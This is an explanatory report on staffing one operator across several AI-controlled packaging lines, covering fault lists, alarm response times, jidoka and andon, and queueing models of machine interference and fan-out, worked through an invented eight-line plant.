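# One operator supervising several AI-controlled production lines: workload, alarms and the limits of monitoring

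## What the operator of several automated lines does

On a highly automated production line, machines form, fill, seal and stack the product while software controls speeds and temperatures. The operator monitors the process, adjusts it, and intervenes when something jams, runs out or drifts. Engineers call this work supervisory control. As automation improves, each line takes less of the operator's time, and it becomes more tempting to assign one person several lines. Whether that job is workable depends on how often the lines need help, how long they can wait for it, and how the operator finds out that they need it. Few researchers have studied people who supervise several AI-controlled lines, so most of the useful evidence comes from control rooms in chemical and power plants, laboratory simulations, and the supervision of several uncrewed aircraft at once.

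### Controllers and monitors

*Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes how operator and automation divide the work in two nested loops. In the outer loop, the operator chooses a set point, such as a furnace's target temperature. In the inner loop, automatic feedback supplies the energy needed to reach it. The operator then checks the result and adjusts the set point if the result is poor.

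Conventional fixed automation covers the inner loop. An engineer writes the rule in advance (hold the sealing jaw at this temperature, stop when the carton magazine is empty), and the machine applies it until somebody edits it. An AI controller also takes over part of the outer loop. It is learned or optimising software that sets a line's speeds, temperatures, sequence or other parameters, and it may change them many times in a shift. A sealing temperature well off the recipe sheet is a fault under a fixed recipe, but under an AI controller it might be a sensible response to damp cardboard or it might be the start of a bad batch, and the operator can't tell which from the reading alone.

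An AI monitor checks camera images or sensor readings for defects and anomalies and raises alarms. It may also be allowed to stop a machine, but it does not steer the process. Suppliers often sell AI control and monitoring together. For example, Krones, which builds bottling lines, advertises AI-driven process optimisation and AI-driven quality assurance on the same equipment, at up to 100,000 containers an hour. It is still useful to distinguish the two functions, because either can fail while the other works.

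How much software can do without a person depends on whether it can change machine settings or only read data. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, a trade feature on factories that run with nobody on the floor, reports that many "digital twins", software models that draw on live data from the equipment, are dashboards that can't send anything back to the machines, so someone has to be awake in the building to read them. By contrast, IIoT World describes a vendor's system in which AI sends its changes directly to the control systems. Anyone setting up an operator's job should find out early which kind of software the lines use, since "AI-powered" covers both.

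### A shift on the floor

Packaging and food lines are a form of discrete processing, the making or packing of separate items. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2019) reports that the largest part of an operator's work there is getting stopped machines running again. Its example is a yoghurt plant where trays of cups kept dropping off a conveyor. The operators stopped the machines, removed the trays, cleaned up and restarted, and seven minutes later it happened again. At the shift handover, an incoming operator said he knew the problem, wiped the belt with a wet sponge, and had no more dropped trays all shift. Dust from the paperboard had made the belt slippery, so the trays turned by perhaps 85 degrees instead of 90 and tipped over in the next section. The machines had no dust sensor, and no designer had thought to add one.

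The story also shows how much of this work leaves the cause of a stop unfixed. Most stops take under two minutes to clear, and an operator under time pressure clears them and moves on. The cause may be several machines upstream of where the trouble appears. Operators without the training to trace it call a maintenance technician, and with several lines to supervise they would have even less time to try.

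Between stops, the operator keeps the machines supplied with film, cartons and labels. This work is also beginning to be automated. For the interpack trade fair, Krones announced a driverless vehicle that delivers packaging material and loads it into the machine, though it presented this as a possible future way of supplying machines.

Alarms on such lines are simple. A pillar of red, yellow and green lights flashes red and sounds an alarm when a machine stops or material runs out. Müller and Oehm report that alarms for a parameter that is merely drifting are rare. This is one gap an AI monitor could fill.

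Operators also check quality. They weigh samples but rely mostly on sight, smell and touch. Biscuit makers judge how well the biscuit has risen, the texture of the crumb, irregularities of shape, and the colour of both the sugar coating and the underside. Some defects can't be detected this way. If yoghurt splashes onto the rim of a cup during filling, the lid will leak, but the cup may look perfect until somebody tests it. When samples come out wrong, the operator adjusts the belt speed or the height of a guide. An AI controller would do much of this adjusting, and the operator would still judge whether it had done so well.

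The operator spends the rest of the shift watching. In its purest form, this means standing over a stream of biscuits for eight hours and picking out the broken ones. AI cameras are an obvious replacement for a person doing that task, but a less obvious one for the experienced operator who knows about the sponge.

### Control room or factory floor

Most research on supervisory control concerns the process industries, which turn fluids and bulk material into products such as fuel, chemicals and electricity. Müller and Oehm compared these industries with discrete processing, which is very different, to see which lessons from that research could transfer.

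| | Process industries | Discrete processing |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Central control room, with colleagues out in the plant | Beside the machines, usually with no control room |
| Pace | Slow; start-up can take hours or days | Fast; the next item shows the effect of a change |
| Pausing | Usually impossible | Possible at any time |
| Interventions | In continuous plants, five or six an hour, of one to four minutes each | Frequent, short and repetitive |
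| Information | Too much | Too little |
| Preparation | Long; in Germany typically a three-year apprenticeship | Often a brief introduction |

For an operator with several lines, being able to pause them matters most. A chemical reaction continues unattended, so a control room operator who is busy elsewhere can lose the whole product. On a packaging line, stopping the machine stops the process, and the loss is mainly output, plus any product the stop itself spoils. A chocolate bar caught under a hot sealing jaw is scrap, for example, but one under an ultrasonic sealer survives because the tools stay cold. A stopped line can therefore be left until the operator is free, although perishable food limits how long. It is hard to see how one person could serve several lines otherwise.

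The information problem makes the idea less promising. Kluge describes control room operators with three or four screens each, through which some systems offer a thousand detailed displays, and operators can get lost among them. The operator beside a packaging line has few measurements but can see yoghurt on the floor. If that person has to supervise eight lines, or work from another building, the direct view is the first thing they lose. Cameras and AI monitors can replace part of it, but they also introduce the control room's problem of too many signals, so the job could easily combine the weaknesses of both settings.

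Control room operators also have help from colleagues that a lone operator lacks. Field operators walk the plant and report what they see and hear to the person at the console. They can see wax building up on a valve, while the control room learns of it only when the valve stops working properly. Kluge's example of a typical control room, at a Canadian nuclear plant, has four control units in one open space. Each unit has an operator for its own reactor, with support staff, and they can all see one another's panels. Findings from such rooms come from people who work within earshot of colleagues, so they may not apply to a lone operator.

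Müller and Oehm found plenty of literature on operators in the process industries but very little on those in discrete processing. They filled the gap with informal observations in a number of companies and conversations with experts, and they call the resulting description tentative and "somewhat speculative". Their comparison of the machinery, such as whether a process can pause, is better supported than their account of what operators do. The operators they describe look after a stretch of conveyor, one machine or a group of machines, and none is in charge of eight complete lines.

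### Who already works this way

*'It can outthink me'*, a 2026 report by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes AI monitoring in daily use at the GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia. Software there has learned to catch mistakes using cameras and sensors throughout the plant. If a camera picks up the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music. Staff know to come running when they hear AC/DC. They hurry because halting one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute, according to the company.

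The Georgia cameras are AI monitors, as defined above, that can stop a line. Other software there flags a motor that is running hot so that the plant can schedule a repair before the motor fails. From headquarters in Kentucky, the vice president of manufacturing can see which machines are down in any of nine plants, and why. This is a limited form of remote oversight, since he telephones the plant manager about the problem rather than clearing the jam himself. NPR had a reporter on the site, which makes its account of the cameras more trustworthy than a press release, but the figures for costs and savings come from the company. The report doesn't give the number of lines per person. The music works only because people are near enough to hear it.

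Claims that one operator can run far more equipment come mostly from the companies that sell it. Primetals Technologies (2024) announced a "Central Operation Cockpit" for a hot-strip mill of thyssenkrupp Steel in Duisburg, due for completion by early 2025. A single operator would control several sections of the mill from a wall of screens, and AI-backed assistants would point out problems. Primetals conceded that more automation can make monitoring more demanding, but promised that the cockpit carries "no risk of information overflow". The history of control rooms does not support a promise that strong. Herzog, Thekale and Kroeg (2026), in *The Central Operation Cockpit*, still described supervision of "entire plant areas by a single operator", but this too is the maker's account. The sections of a rolling mill are also consecutive stages of one process, so the case provides little evidence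 about independent lines that can all stop at once.

Chinese reports of "dark factories", which run with almost nobody on the floor, are similar. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a visit to a machine-tool maker in Shenyang. A section head there said that one person used to run at most two machine tools, loading them by hand, and that the automated line had raised production efficiency by 50 percent. He did not say how many machines each person runs now. At a mining company of the Ansteel group, staff control the whole process from a room two kilometres away, but the report does not give the number of staff. The reporters saw the sites, but the performance claims come from the companies.

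Research has only reached the demonstration stage. In *Operator as a Service*, Ojer, Valdes and colleagues (2025) propose skilled remote operators who oversee several production lines and whom factories call on when needed. They tested the idea on one automated assembly line. Vicomtech, the Spanish research centre behind the project, describes a demonstration in which a robot assembles small cars to order. When the robot meets a blocked screw or a wheel it can't recognise, the remote operator receives a warning, looks at the scene and works out a fix in a 3D application, which the robot then carries out. This shows that a person can fix a problem on a line remotely, but not what happens when three lines need help at once. Vicomtech presents the supervision of several factories as a vision of the future.

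According to Control Global's *Remote operations require a different design mindset*, an alarm that calls for a response has different implications for on-site and remote operators. Engineers must also decide what the plant does if the connection fails. A remote operator still depends on a robot or a colleague to physically clear a jam. Some makers are publicly cautious about autonomy. A Krones representative told PETnology that bottling is moving towards more autonomy "in a controlled and gradual way".

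### Eight lines and three routes

None of these accounts gives the figures needed for a staffing decision, so this report uses an invented plant as its running example. The plant has eight similar packaging lines, on which machines erect cartons, fill them, glue them shut and stack them on pallets. Each line has an AI controller, which adjusts the speed, glue temperature and other settings, and a separate AI monitor, which checks camera images and sensor readings and raises alarms. One operator supervises all eight lines for an eight-hour shift. The operator works on the floor, has a screen that shows the state of every line, and can call a maintenance technician.

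The operator learns of a problem in one of three ways. A carton may jam on line 3, for example, and stop the line. On line 5, the AI monitor may detect crooked labels and sound an alarm while the line keeps running. On line 7, the glue may have been slightly too cool for an hour, but the cartons look normal on camera, so the operator finds out only by picking one up and feeling the flap give.

The Georgia plant's response to a wrong gasket combines the first two routes, since the line stops and the music starts at the same time. Both routes work only if somebody foresaw the fault or software has learned to detect it. The third works only if the operator is at the right line with time to look, and adding lines weakens this route the most. An operator who divides eight hours equally among eight lines has one hour for each, and loses part of that hour to every jam, empty magazine and alarm on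 the other seven.

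## Sorting faults by who or what must respond

Some faults on a packaging line need a response within a second, and others can wait until next week. An operator with eight lines is useful only for the faults in between. The person setting up the job identifies these by listing the faults, working out how long each can wait, and comparing that with the time the operator realistically needs.

### Building the fault list

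The frequent short stops on the list come from the stop logs that machine controls keep, and the breakdowns that needed a technician come from maintenance records. Engineers also carry out a hazard analysis, working through the line to identify what could injure somebody or spoil the product. This adds events that have never happened, such as somebody reaching into the palletiser while it is moving.

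The hazard analysis for an AI-controlled line has to include the controller, which could choose a bad setting or hide a fault by compensating for it. If a glue nozzle is slowly clogging, for example, the controller might raise the pressure to keep the cartons sound, and nobody would notice the clog until the controller could not raise the pressure any further. The plant should keep a record of the controller's setting changes, because the earliest sign of trouble may be there.

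For each fault, the list gives its frequency, handling time, consequence, first detectable sign and response time budget, which is the time from that sign until it is too late to act.

A stop log can include routine stops as well as faults. Klaeger, Schult and Oehm (2019), in *Using anomaly detection to support classification of fast running (packaging) processes*, recorded signals from 40 sensors on a cartoner, a machine that puts products into boxes, at a food producer. They did not treat every stop as a defect, because operators also stop the machine when packaging material runs out or when it needs cleaning. But discarding all manual stops would also be a mistake, because operators make some of them to prevent a jam. Healthcare Packaging's *AstraZeneca increases packaging line uptime* describes this on a cartoner that also stopped for faults about every 34 minutes. Voigt (2009), in *Fault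 Diagnosis for Linked Packaging Lines*, adds that on linked machines it is hard to identify which component caused a stop, because the material flows within the line depend on one another.

Many plants also keep fault logs by hand. According to *Selbstlernende Assistenzsysteme für Maschinenbediener* by Schult, Oehm and colleagues, staff record when a fault occurred, how long it lasted, what kind it was and what the operator did about it. But they use different names for the same fault, and often keep the log only because the company requires it. Someone who knows the line has to merge entries for the same fault before counting them.

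Someone also has to watch the line in person. Fraunhofer IVV's *Effizienzanalysen von Verarbeitungsanalysen*, a service page from a German packaging research institute, recommends 48 to 72 hours of observation during normal production. The analysts agree the boundaries of the system with the plant, divide the system into sections, and record its behaviour with tablets, optical counters and cameras. The institute sells this service, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but observation does find problems that a stop log omits. Klaeger's team watched their cartoner for three seven-hour shifts and noted 53 defects, of which 37 were products misplaced in the bucket chain that carried them. The machine detected most of these 37 itself, and they rarely stopped it.

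The first detectable sign is often the hardest entry to fill in. Schult and colleagues describe a newly installed yoghurt line where, during 72 hours of observation, cardboard trays repeatedly collided and jammed on the way to the palletiser. The staff adjusted the guides and tried many other fixes, but somebody found the cause only after a change of shift. A hot-glue nozzle on an upstream machine was slightly dirty, so some of the glued flaps came open in transit and the trays twisted and jammed. A short cleaning fixed it. The obvious log entry would have been "conveyor jam", with no warning sign. But the open flaps also made the light barriers along the conveyor switch slightly late, which software could detect. If the plant lists the fault as "dirty nozzle" and the late switching as its first sign, somebody may have time to act before the trays collide.

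### How often packaging lines stop

Published figures for fault frequency vary widely. Müller and Oehm cite an average of 4.5 minutes between faults on dairy packaging equipment early in its life, and 748 minutes at a juice bottling plant. Over an eight-hour shift, that is more than a hundred faults in the dairy and fewer than one in the juice plant. Müller and Oehm attribute the difference to age, since machines fail more often when they are new and when they wear out. Age probably matters, but the two studies also counted different things, which could explain most of the difference.

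The juice figure comes from *A case study of investigating reliability and maintainability in a Greek juice bottling company* (Tsarouhas, Arvanitoyannis and Ampatzis, 2009), which analysed 45 months of failures and repairs on an automated line. A failure occurred every 12.5 hours, which matches the 748 minutes after rounding, and the mean repair took about two hours. These failures are breakdowns rather than short stops. If the line had also stopped for one minute in every fifteen and the data had included those stops, there would have been about 50 short stops for each breakdown, and the mean repair time would have been between three and four minutes. So either this line had hardly any short stops or the records left them out.

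Incomplete records seem the more likely explanation, because other bottling lines do have many short stops. *Micro downtime*, a case study of lines at the drinks company San Benedetto, attributed 57 percent of inefficiency to stops shorter than 15 minutes.

Müller and Oehm take the 4.5 minutes from a 2015 study by Schult, Beck and Majschak. That study is part of a series of efficiency analyses at Fraunhofer IVV which, according to Schult and colleagues, includes over 6,000 hours of observation in food processing and packaging since 1995. Interruptions shorter than two minutes dominated. The dairy figure therefore comes from researchers who look for the short stops that seem to be missing from the juice data. It also describes new equipment at its most troublesome.

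A broader average is more useful for planning. Klaeger and colleagues report that faults came less than 15 minutes apart on average in 7,000 hours of manual observation by the same institute, and that 66 percent of interruptions took less than two minutes to fix. *Selbstlernende Bedienerassistenzsysteme in Verarbeitungsmaschinen*, by Schult, Klaeger and colleagues, also gives the 66 percent figure and credits it to a 2017 student project at the Technical University of Dresden that examined unplanned machine stops. These papers come from one research group and share data, so they don't confirm one another independently. Machines also vary a lot. The cartoner that Klaeger's team watched had very few breakdowns, which surprised them.

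These numbers can't replace a count at the plant itself, which has to include stops that last under a minute. A staffing plan based only on maintenance records could miss nearly all of the operator's calls.

### How long the operator takes to respond

In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield, an alarm consultant writing about chemical plants, divides the response to an alarm into detecting it, investigating the cause, deciding what to do, doing it, and monitoring whether it worked. His operator sits at a console. On a factory floor, the operator also has to walk to the machine, and with several lines may have to finish another job first. The response time to compare with the budget is therefore the sum of noticing, finishing or leaving the current task, travelling, diagnosing and acting. Monitoring afterwards adds to the handling time but not to the response time, because the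 fault has stopped doing damage by then.

Suppose the AI monitor on line 5 of the invented eight-line plant detects crooked labels and raises an alarm while the line keeps running. Cartons take four minutes to travel from the labeller to the palletiser, and once a badly labelled carton is stacked, somebody has to take the pallet apart. The operator therefore has four minutes to straighten the label roll and send the bad cartons down a side conveyor.

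| Step | Operator clearing a jam on line 2 | Operator free |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 20 s | 20 s |
| Finishing the current task | 120 s | 0 s |
| Walking to line 5 | 50 s | 50 s |
| Diagnosing | 60 s | 60 s |
| Acting | 40 s | 40 s |
| Total | 290 s (4 min 50 s) | 170 s (2 min 50 s) |

A free operator has more than a minute to spare, but a busy one reaches line 5 with 50 seconds left, too little even to finish the diagnosis. An alarm can therefore work in a trial on one line and fail when the same person supervises eight. The busy case here is fairly ordinary. About a third of stops take longer than two minutes, and an alarm is more likely to arrive during a long repair than a short one because long repairs take up more of the shift. Other lines may also be waiting, and the staffing calculation has to account for them.

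Diagnosis varies more than any other step. In one of Hollifield's examples, an alarm sounds because a pump that should be running has stopped. The operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. His other example is a high level in a tank with three inflows and three outflows. Any of the six flows could be wrong, alone or in combination, and an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. These are an experienced consultant's estimates rather than measurements, but the contrast is convincing and matters for AI monitors. Klaeger's team had to group every kind of fault under the single label "defect", because some kinds had occurred only once or twice in their data. An operator who received an alarm from that software would know that something was wrong with a carton but not what, and would need time to find out.

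If the budget is shorter than the realistic response time, the plant can't rely on the operator to prevent the damage. Training might shorten the diagnosis, but not the walk or the delay from the jam on line 2, so an alarm would come too late. The plant can try to lengthen the budget, for example with a longer conveyor before the palletiser, or shorten the response. If the operator could stop line 5 from a handheld screen, they could contain the fault in seconds and diagnose it later. Restarting the line remotely, however, could injure someone with a hand in the machine. If the plant can't practically lengthen the budget or shorten the response enough, the machine has to respond automatically.

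### Choosing a response for each fault

Faults that can injure somebody come first, however rare they are. They need a safety function, a part of the control system designed specifically to protect people, such as a switch that cuts power to the palletiser when its gate opens. It must work even when the AI controller has failed, so it can't depend on the controller's software or sensors. An ordinary automatic stop, which protects the product and the machine, is the default for any other fault that leaves the operator too little time to respond.

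An alarm is appropriate when the operator has something to do and time to do it. Hollifield would reserve alarms for abnormal conditions or malfunctions that need operator action to avoid a consequence, and he complains that most alarm systems also include ordinary status messages. A notice that line 4 has changed carton size, for example, should appear on the screen without a sound.

Silent faults need a scheduled check. In the worst case, a fault begins just after one check and nobody finds it until the next, so the interval between checks plus the time needed to act must fit within the time available. For the weak glue on line 7, if finished pallets stand for two hours before the lorry leaves, and finding and holding the affected ones takes 15 minutes, checks can be at most an hour and three quarters apart. With hourly checks, the operator can be a little late but can't skip one. At two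 minutes per line, checking eight lines every hour also takes 16 minutes of that hour away from other work.

The remaining events need only a log entry. Klaeger's cartoner sometimes failed to pick up a sheet of cardboard and tried again, stopping only after repeated failures. Interrupting the operator for each failed attempt would achieve nothing. But a rising number of retries may mean that a suction cup is wearing out, so a technician should read the log every week or so.

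Here is part of the fault list for the invented plant. All the figures are made up, and the jams are much rarer than the Fraunhofer observations would suggest.

| Fault | Frequency per line | Handling time | Consequence | First detectable sign | Budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opened while palletiser moves | None so far | 5 min | Injury | Gate switch | Under 1 s | Safety function |
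| Carton jam | 6 a shift | 1–2 min | Crushed cartons | Blocked light barrier | 2 s | Automatic stop, then a call |
| Crooked labels | 1 a shift | 2 min | Pallet to take apart | Camera image | 4 min | Alarm, with a stop if unresolved |
| Leaning stack | 1 a week | 5 min | Collapsed pallet | Camera image | 15 min | Alarm |
| Weak glue | 1 a month | 15 min | Cartons open in transit | Flap gives when pulled | 2 h | Hourly check |
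| Cardboard pick-up that succeeds on retry | 20 a shift | None | None at first | Retry count | Weeks | Log entry |

Automatic stops cost money, as they do at the GE Appliances plant, and a stop costs as much after a false detection as after a real one. If a fault spoils one cheap carton in a thousand, it may be better to let the line run and reject the bad cartons.

### Jidoka and andon

Jidoka is Toyota's term for building machines that stop themselves when a fault occurs. The company traces it to Sakichi Toyoda, the inventor in its founding family, whose looms stopped when a thread broke. A loom that couldn't stop itself would keep weaving flawed cloth until somebody noticed, so a worker had to watch it closely. Toyoda's looms allowed one worker to tend many machines and go only to the ones that had stopped.

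Stopping the machine also allows more time to respond. A carton jam must be dealt with within two seconds while the machine is running, but once the machine has stopped, waiting mainly reduces output.

The worker still has to know which machine has stopped. Toyota uses an andon, a lamp or lighted board that shows where somebody needs help. The light pillars on packaging machines and the rock music at the GE plant in Georgia serve the same purpose. On Toyota's assembly lines, workers can also trigger the andon by pulling a cord, which calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops if the problem remains.

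This arrangement would suit the crooked labels on line 5. The AI monitor raises the alarm immediately, and the line stops after three and a half minutes if the fault is still there. A free operator fixes the labels in 2 minutes 50 seconds, before the line stops. A busy operator needs 4 minutes 50 seconds, so the plant loses 80 seconds of output but doesn't have to take a pallet apart.

Jidoka catches only the faults that somebody has built a machine to detect. A loom that stops for a broken thread will still weave a whole roll in the wrong colour. AI monitors can detect more kinds of fault, but probably not all of them. In Klaeger's study, 87 percent of the items that the best combination of methods marked as defective were in fact defective, but it found only 49 percent of the defects. These figures are uncertain because the team had no fully reliable record of which items were defective.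 The team considered the performance good enough for assisting an operator but possibly not for a fully automated system. A newer detector may well do better, but before a plant replaces a scheduled check with an AI monitor, it should find out what share of the faults targeted by that check the monitor misses.

Stopping a line also doesn't remove the cause of the fault. Toyota treats each stop as a reason to look for the cause, but packaging operators often just clear the stop. Schult and colleagues describe how this habit perpetuates itself, because the faults return and manufacturers respond with better machine design, which leaves operators with even less chance to learn how the process works. High staff turnover and the number of machines per person also make it harder to gain experience. An operator with eight lines will struggle to break this cycle alone, so the plant should set a limit,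 such as three identical stops in an hour, after which a technician takes over the search for the cause.

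## Working out how many lines one operator can serve

Each line assigned to an operator adds calls for attention, and some come while the operator is busy elsewhere. If a line has stopped, it stays idle until the operator is free. Engineers call the resulting loss of production "machine interference", and the number of lines one operator can serve depends mainly on how much of it the plant's managers will accept.

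Suppose that each line in the invented plant needs the operator once in every 30 minutes of running, and that a call takes three minutes on average. Jams and crooked labels account for about seven calls per line in a shift, and refills and other short stops make up the rest. False alarms count too, because the operator has to go and look. Calls can overlap, so averages alone can make the workload look more manageable than it is. With eight lines, for example, each line needs three minutes in every 33, so together they need 24, which leaves the operator nine to spare on average.

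### The machine interference model

The standard model assumes that running times and handling times both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones rare. This means a line that has run for an hour is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just restarted. The operator handles calls one at a time, in the order they arrive, and each line stays stopped until the operator has dealt with its call.

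Let N be the number of lines and r the mean handling time divided by the mean running time, here 3/30 = 0.1. Let Pₙ be the share of time during which exactly n lines are down. At such times N − n lines are still running, and each of them stops once in 30 minutes on average. The operator clears a call every three minutes. Over a long period, the plant must go from n lines down to n + 1 as often as it comes back, so

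Pₙ · (N − n)/30 = Pₙ₊₁ · 1/3, or Pₙ₊₁ = (N − n) · r · Pₙ.

Applying this step repeatedly gives P₁ = N · r · P₀, then P₂ = N · (N − 1) · r² · P₀, and in general Pₙ = N!/(N − n)! · rⁿ · P₀. (N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, and 0! counts as 1.) The shares must add up to one, so the chance that the operator is free is

P₀ = 1 / Σ N!/(N − n)! · rⁿ, summed from n = 0 to N.

For four lines the sum is 1 + 0.4 + 0.12 + 0.024 + 0.0024 = 1.5464. The operator is therefore free 65 percent of the time, and the utilisation from calls is 35 percent.

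The other results follow from P₀. Lines must stop as often as the operator restarts them, so the average number running is (1 − P₀)/r, or 3.5 of the four. A line's full cycle of running, waiting and handling lasts N × 3/(1 − P₀) minutes, or 34 minutes. Running takes 30 of those minutes and handling takes three, so the mean wait is one minute. A spreadsheet can build the sum one production line at a time by multiplying the previous total by N · r and adding 1.

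Trastelis (1978), in *Mathematical Man-Machine Analysis for a Weave Room with Collaborating Weavers*, traces this kind of calculation to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Fry worked out the delays to telephone calls of equal length in 1928. Textile mills had the same problem with looms. In 1950 Henry Ashcroft published tables for one operator whose repairs all take the same time, and showed how to treat other distributions of repair time. Benson and Cox published tables in 1951 for exponentially distributed repair times, the case derived above. Haque and Armstrong (2007), in *A survey of the machine interference problem*, cite dozens of later extensions, including models for unlike machines, patrolling operators and several types of failure.

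Models of this kind can predict output well where the machines are similar. *A revised method for allocating the optimum number of similar machines* (Hadad and Keren, 2016) uses a simpler calculation based on the binomial distribution, which came within about 2 percent of the actual hourly output in its one case study. But output is a poor guide to waiting time. Between four lines and eight, the share of lines running falls by less than six percentage points, while the mean wait more than triples.

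### From four lines to twelve

| Lines | Utilisation from calls | Lines running | Stops that find the operator busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 88% | 27% | 1.0 min |
| 6 | 52% | 86% | 44% | 1.9 min |
| 8 | 66% | 83% | 59% | 3.3 min |
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 73% | 5.2 min |
| 12 | 88% | 73% | 84% | 7.9 min |

The mean wait includes stops that the operator can attend to immediately. Three or more lines are down at the same time for 20 percent of the shift when the operator has eight lines, and for less than 2 percent when the operator has four.

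These waits matter most for faults with a short response time budget. The budget for crooked labels on line 5 is four minutes. A free operator needs 2 minutes 50 seconds of that, so a busy one can spend at most 70 seconds finishing other work first. In the model, about half of all calls wait longer than 70 seconds when the operator has eight lines, compared with a fifth when the operator has four.

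Over an eight-hour shift, eight lines with one operator lose about 346 line-minutes to waiting. With two operators serving four lines each, the total loss is about 109. If the two share all eight lines and whoever is free takes the next call, it falls to about 31. Trastelis credits the Swedish writer Palm with showing that such sharing always makes better use of workers, at least in theory. In practice, two operators who share eight lines walk further than if they kept to four each, and they need to agree on who takes each call.

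A second operator is worth adding only if the extra output is worth more than the wages. Modern Machine Shop's *Multiple Machine Operation* points out that sharing an operator between machines saves only the cost of one operator, so the saving soon disappears when the machines are expensive. Splitting the invented plant's eight lines between two people adds about 216 line-minutes of running per shift. This is slightly less than the reduction in waiting, because lines that run more also stop more. If an operator costs $320 a shift, the second one covers that cost once a minute of one line's output is worth about $1.50. GE Appliances claims that a halted assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute. Even at $300, just over one extra minute of running per shift would cover the second operator's cost.

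### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control. They calculate it by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

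For the invented plant, fan-out is 30/3 + 1 = 11 lines. If every line stopped on a perfect schedule, the operator would finish with one just as the next needed attention, and 91 percent of the lines would be running. With random stops, the interference model predicts 84 percent operator utilisation and 76 percent of lines running, with an average wait of more than six minutes per call. Eleven is therefore an upper limit, and a real operator serving that many lines would have long queues.

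Olsen and Goodrich expected real teams to fall short of the formula's prediction. A person with more robots has more to remember about what each was doing, so every interaction takes longer. They suggest measuring fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. A plant could add lines in the same way, but it would have to track waiting times as well as output. In the model, total output is still rising at the twelfth line, when calls already wait nearly eight minutes.

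Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then calculated interaction time from the formula. Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich note that people who don't trust a robot intervene sooner. An operator who doubts the AI controller on line 7 will probably visit it more often than its stops require, and those visits should be included in the count.

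The fan-out formula leaves out waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested how much waiting matters. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military aircraft that flew planned missions, and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when queued behind another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed help.

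Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula, which cut estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the planning software. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. It was largest with software that recommended ways to avoid busy periods, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The difference between the two kinds of waiting is more persuasive, and the interference model includes only one of them, the wait in the queue.

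How far this applies to a factory depends on how the operator learns of a problem. A stopped packaging line is hard to overlook, at least for somebody nearby, because there is a red light and the conveyor is silent. Weak glue on a running line could go unnoticed for much longer than 264 seconds. Substituting the waits from the table into the revised formula gives about six lines for the invented plant. That is probably too low for ordinary stops, because the operator is working on one line while another waits in the queue, and the formula counts that work twice.

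### Walking, uneven lines and other work

The interference model leaves out walking unless the planner adds it to the handling time. According to Trastelis, a weaver walks about 240 feet a minute, and the average walk between two random looms in a 200-by-100-foot room is about 100 feet, or 25 seconds. The most common repair, to a broken warp thread, takes only 51 seconds. On Trastelis's typical figures, 50 looms would need about 52 minutes of repairs an hour, which one weaver could just manage. Walking would add another 30 minutes, so one weaver could not serve them all unless the looms were closer together.

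On the invented plant, walking to line 5 took 50 seconds. If that walk is typical and the three minutes don't already include it, utilisation on eight lines rises from 66 to 77 percent, and the share of lines running falls from 83 to 76 percent. An observer timing calls should therefore start when the operator sets off.

The spread of handling times matters as much as their average. In *On the Productivity of Machines Tended by a Single Operator*, Joffe (1971) calculated results for repair times that can vary less than exponential ones. In the extreme case, where every call takes exactly three minutes, the mean wait on eight lines drops from 3.3 minutes to 2.0. If nine calls in ten average 1.5 minutes and the tenth averages 16.5, the overall mean is still three minutes, but the mean wait rises to 5.9 because other lines queue behind the long repairs. Trastelis describes weaving mills that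 dealt with this by giving any job longer than a minute or two to a helper. A packaging plant could likewise tell the operator to call the technician if a line isn't running again within, say, five minutes.

Differences in how often the lines stop are less of a problem, if their calls take about equally long to handle. If one of the eight lines stopped every ten minutes of running and the other seven every 42, total demand would be roughly the same as with equal lines, and the operator would be busy 64 percent of the time. The bad line would run only 66 percent of the time, so it would still be worth fixing.

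The number of machines an operator runs is a poor guide to their workload. Zhou, Kong and Chen (2021), in *Influence of Man-Machine Ratio on System Performance*, describe a car electronics line where three operators ran 16 machines. The operator with three machines spent 42 seconds loading and unloading each part, while the operator with nine spent 26. Their calculation favoured giving the first operator five machines, but a plant should be wary of this recommendation because it would raise that person's hand work to 47 seconds. Their queueing formula also assumes that calls arrive at the same rate however many machines are already waiting. For the eight packaging lines, that assumption would raise estimated utilisation from 66 to 77 percent, excluding walking time.

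A more serious weakness of the basic model is that it treats stops as independent. If the compressed air fails and all eight lines need a three-minute restart, the last one waits 21 minutes and the lines together lose 84 minutes to waiting. With two operators serving four lines each, the total would be 36 minutes. AI control adds new shared causes, since one software update may reach all eight controllers on the same night. A delivery of damp cardboard could also push every controller towards its limits within the same hour. Stops with a shared cause cluster in time, so the stop log can show how often they happen. If the log shows such clusters, a planner should use it to simulate the plant rather than rely on the formula.

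Operators also have work besides answering calls. Modern Machine Shop lists setting up machines, measuring parts, replacing dull tools and cleaning, and notes that an operator in the middle of a set-up usually continues to a convenient stopping point before going to a machine that has finished. At the invented plant, the hourly check for weak glue takes two minutes per line. Calls can interrupt it, but somebody still has to finish it within the hour. The model also omits mistakes that operators make when calls overlap, which create more work.

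### A ceiling near 70 percent

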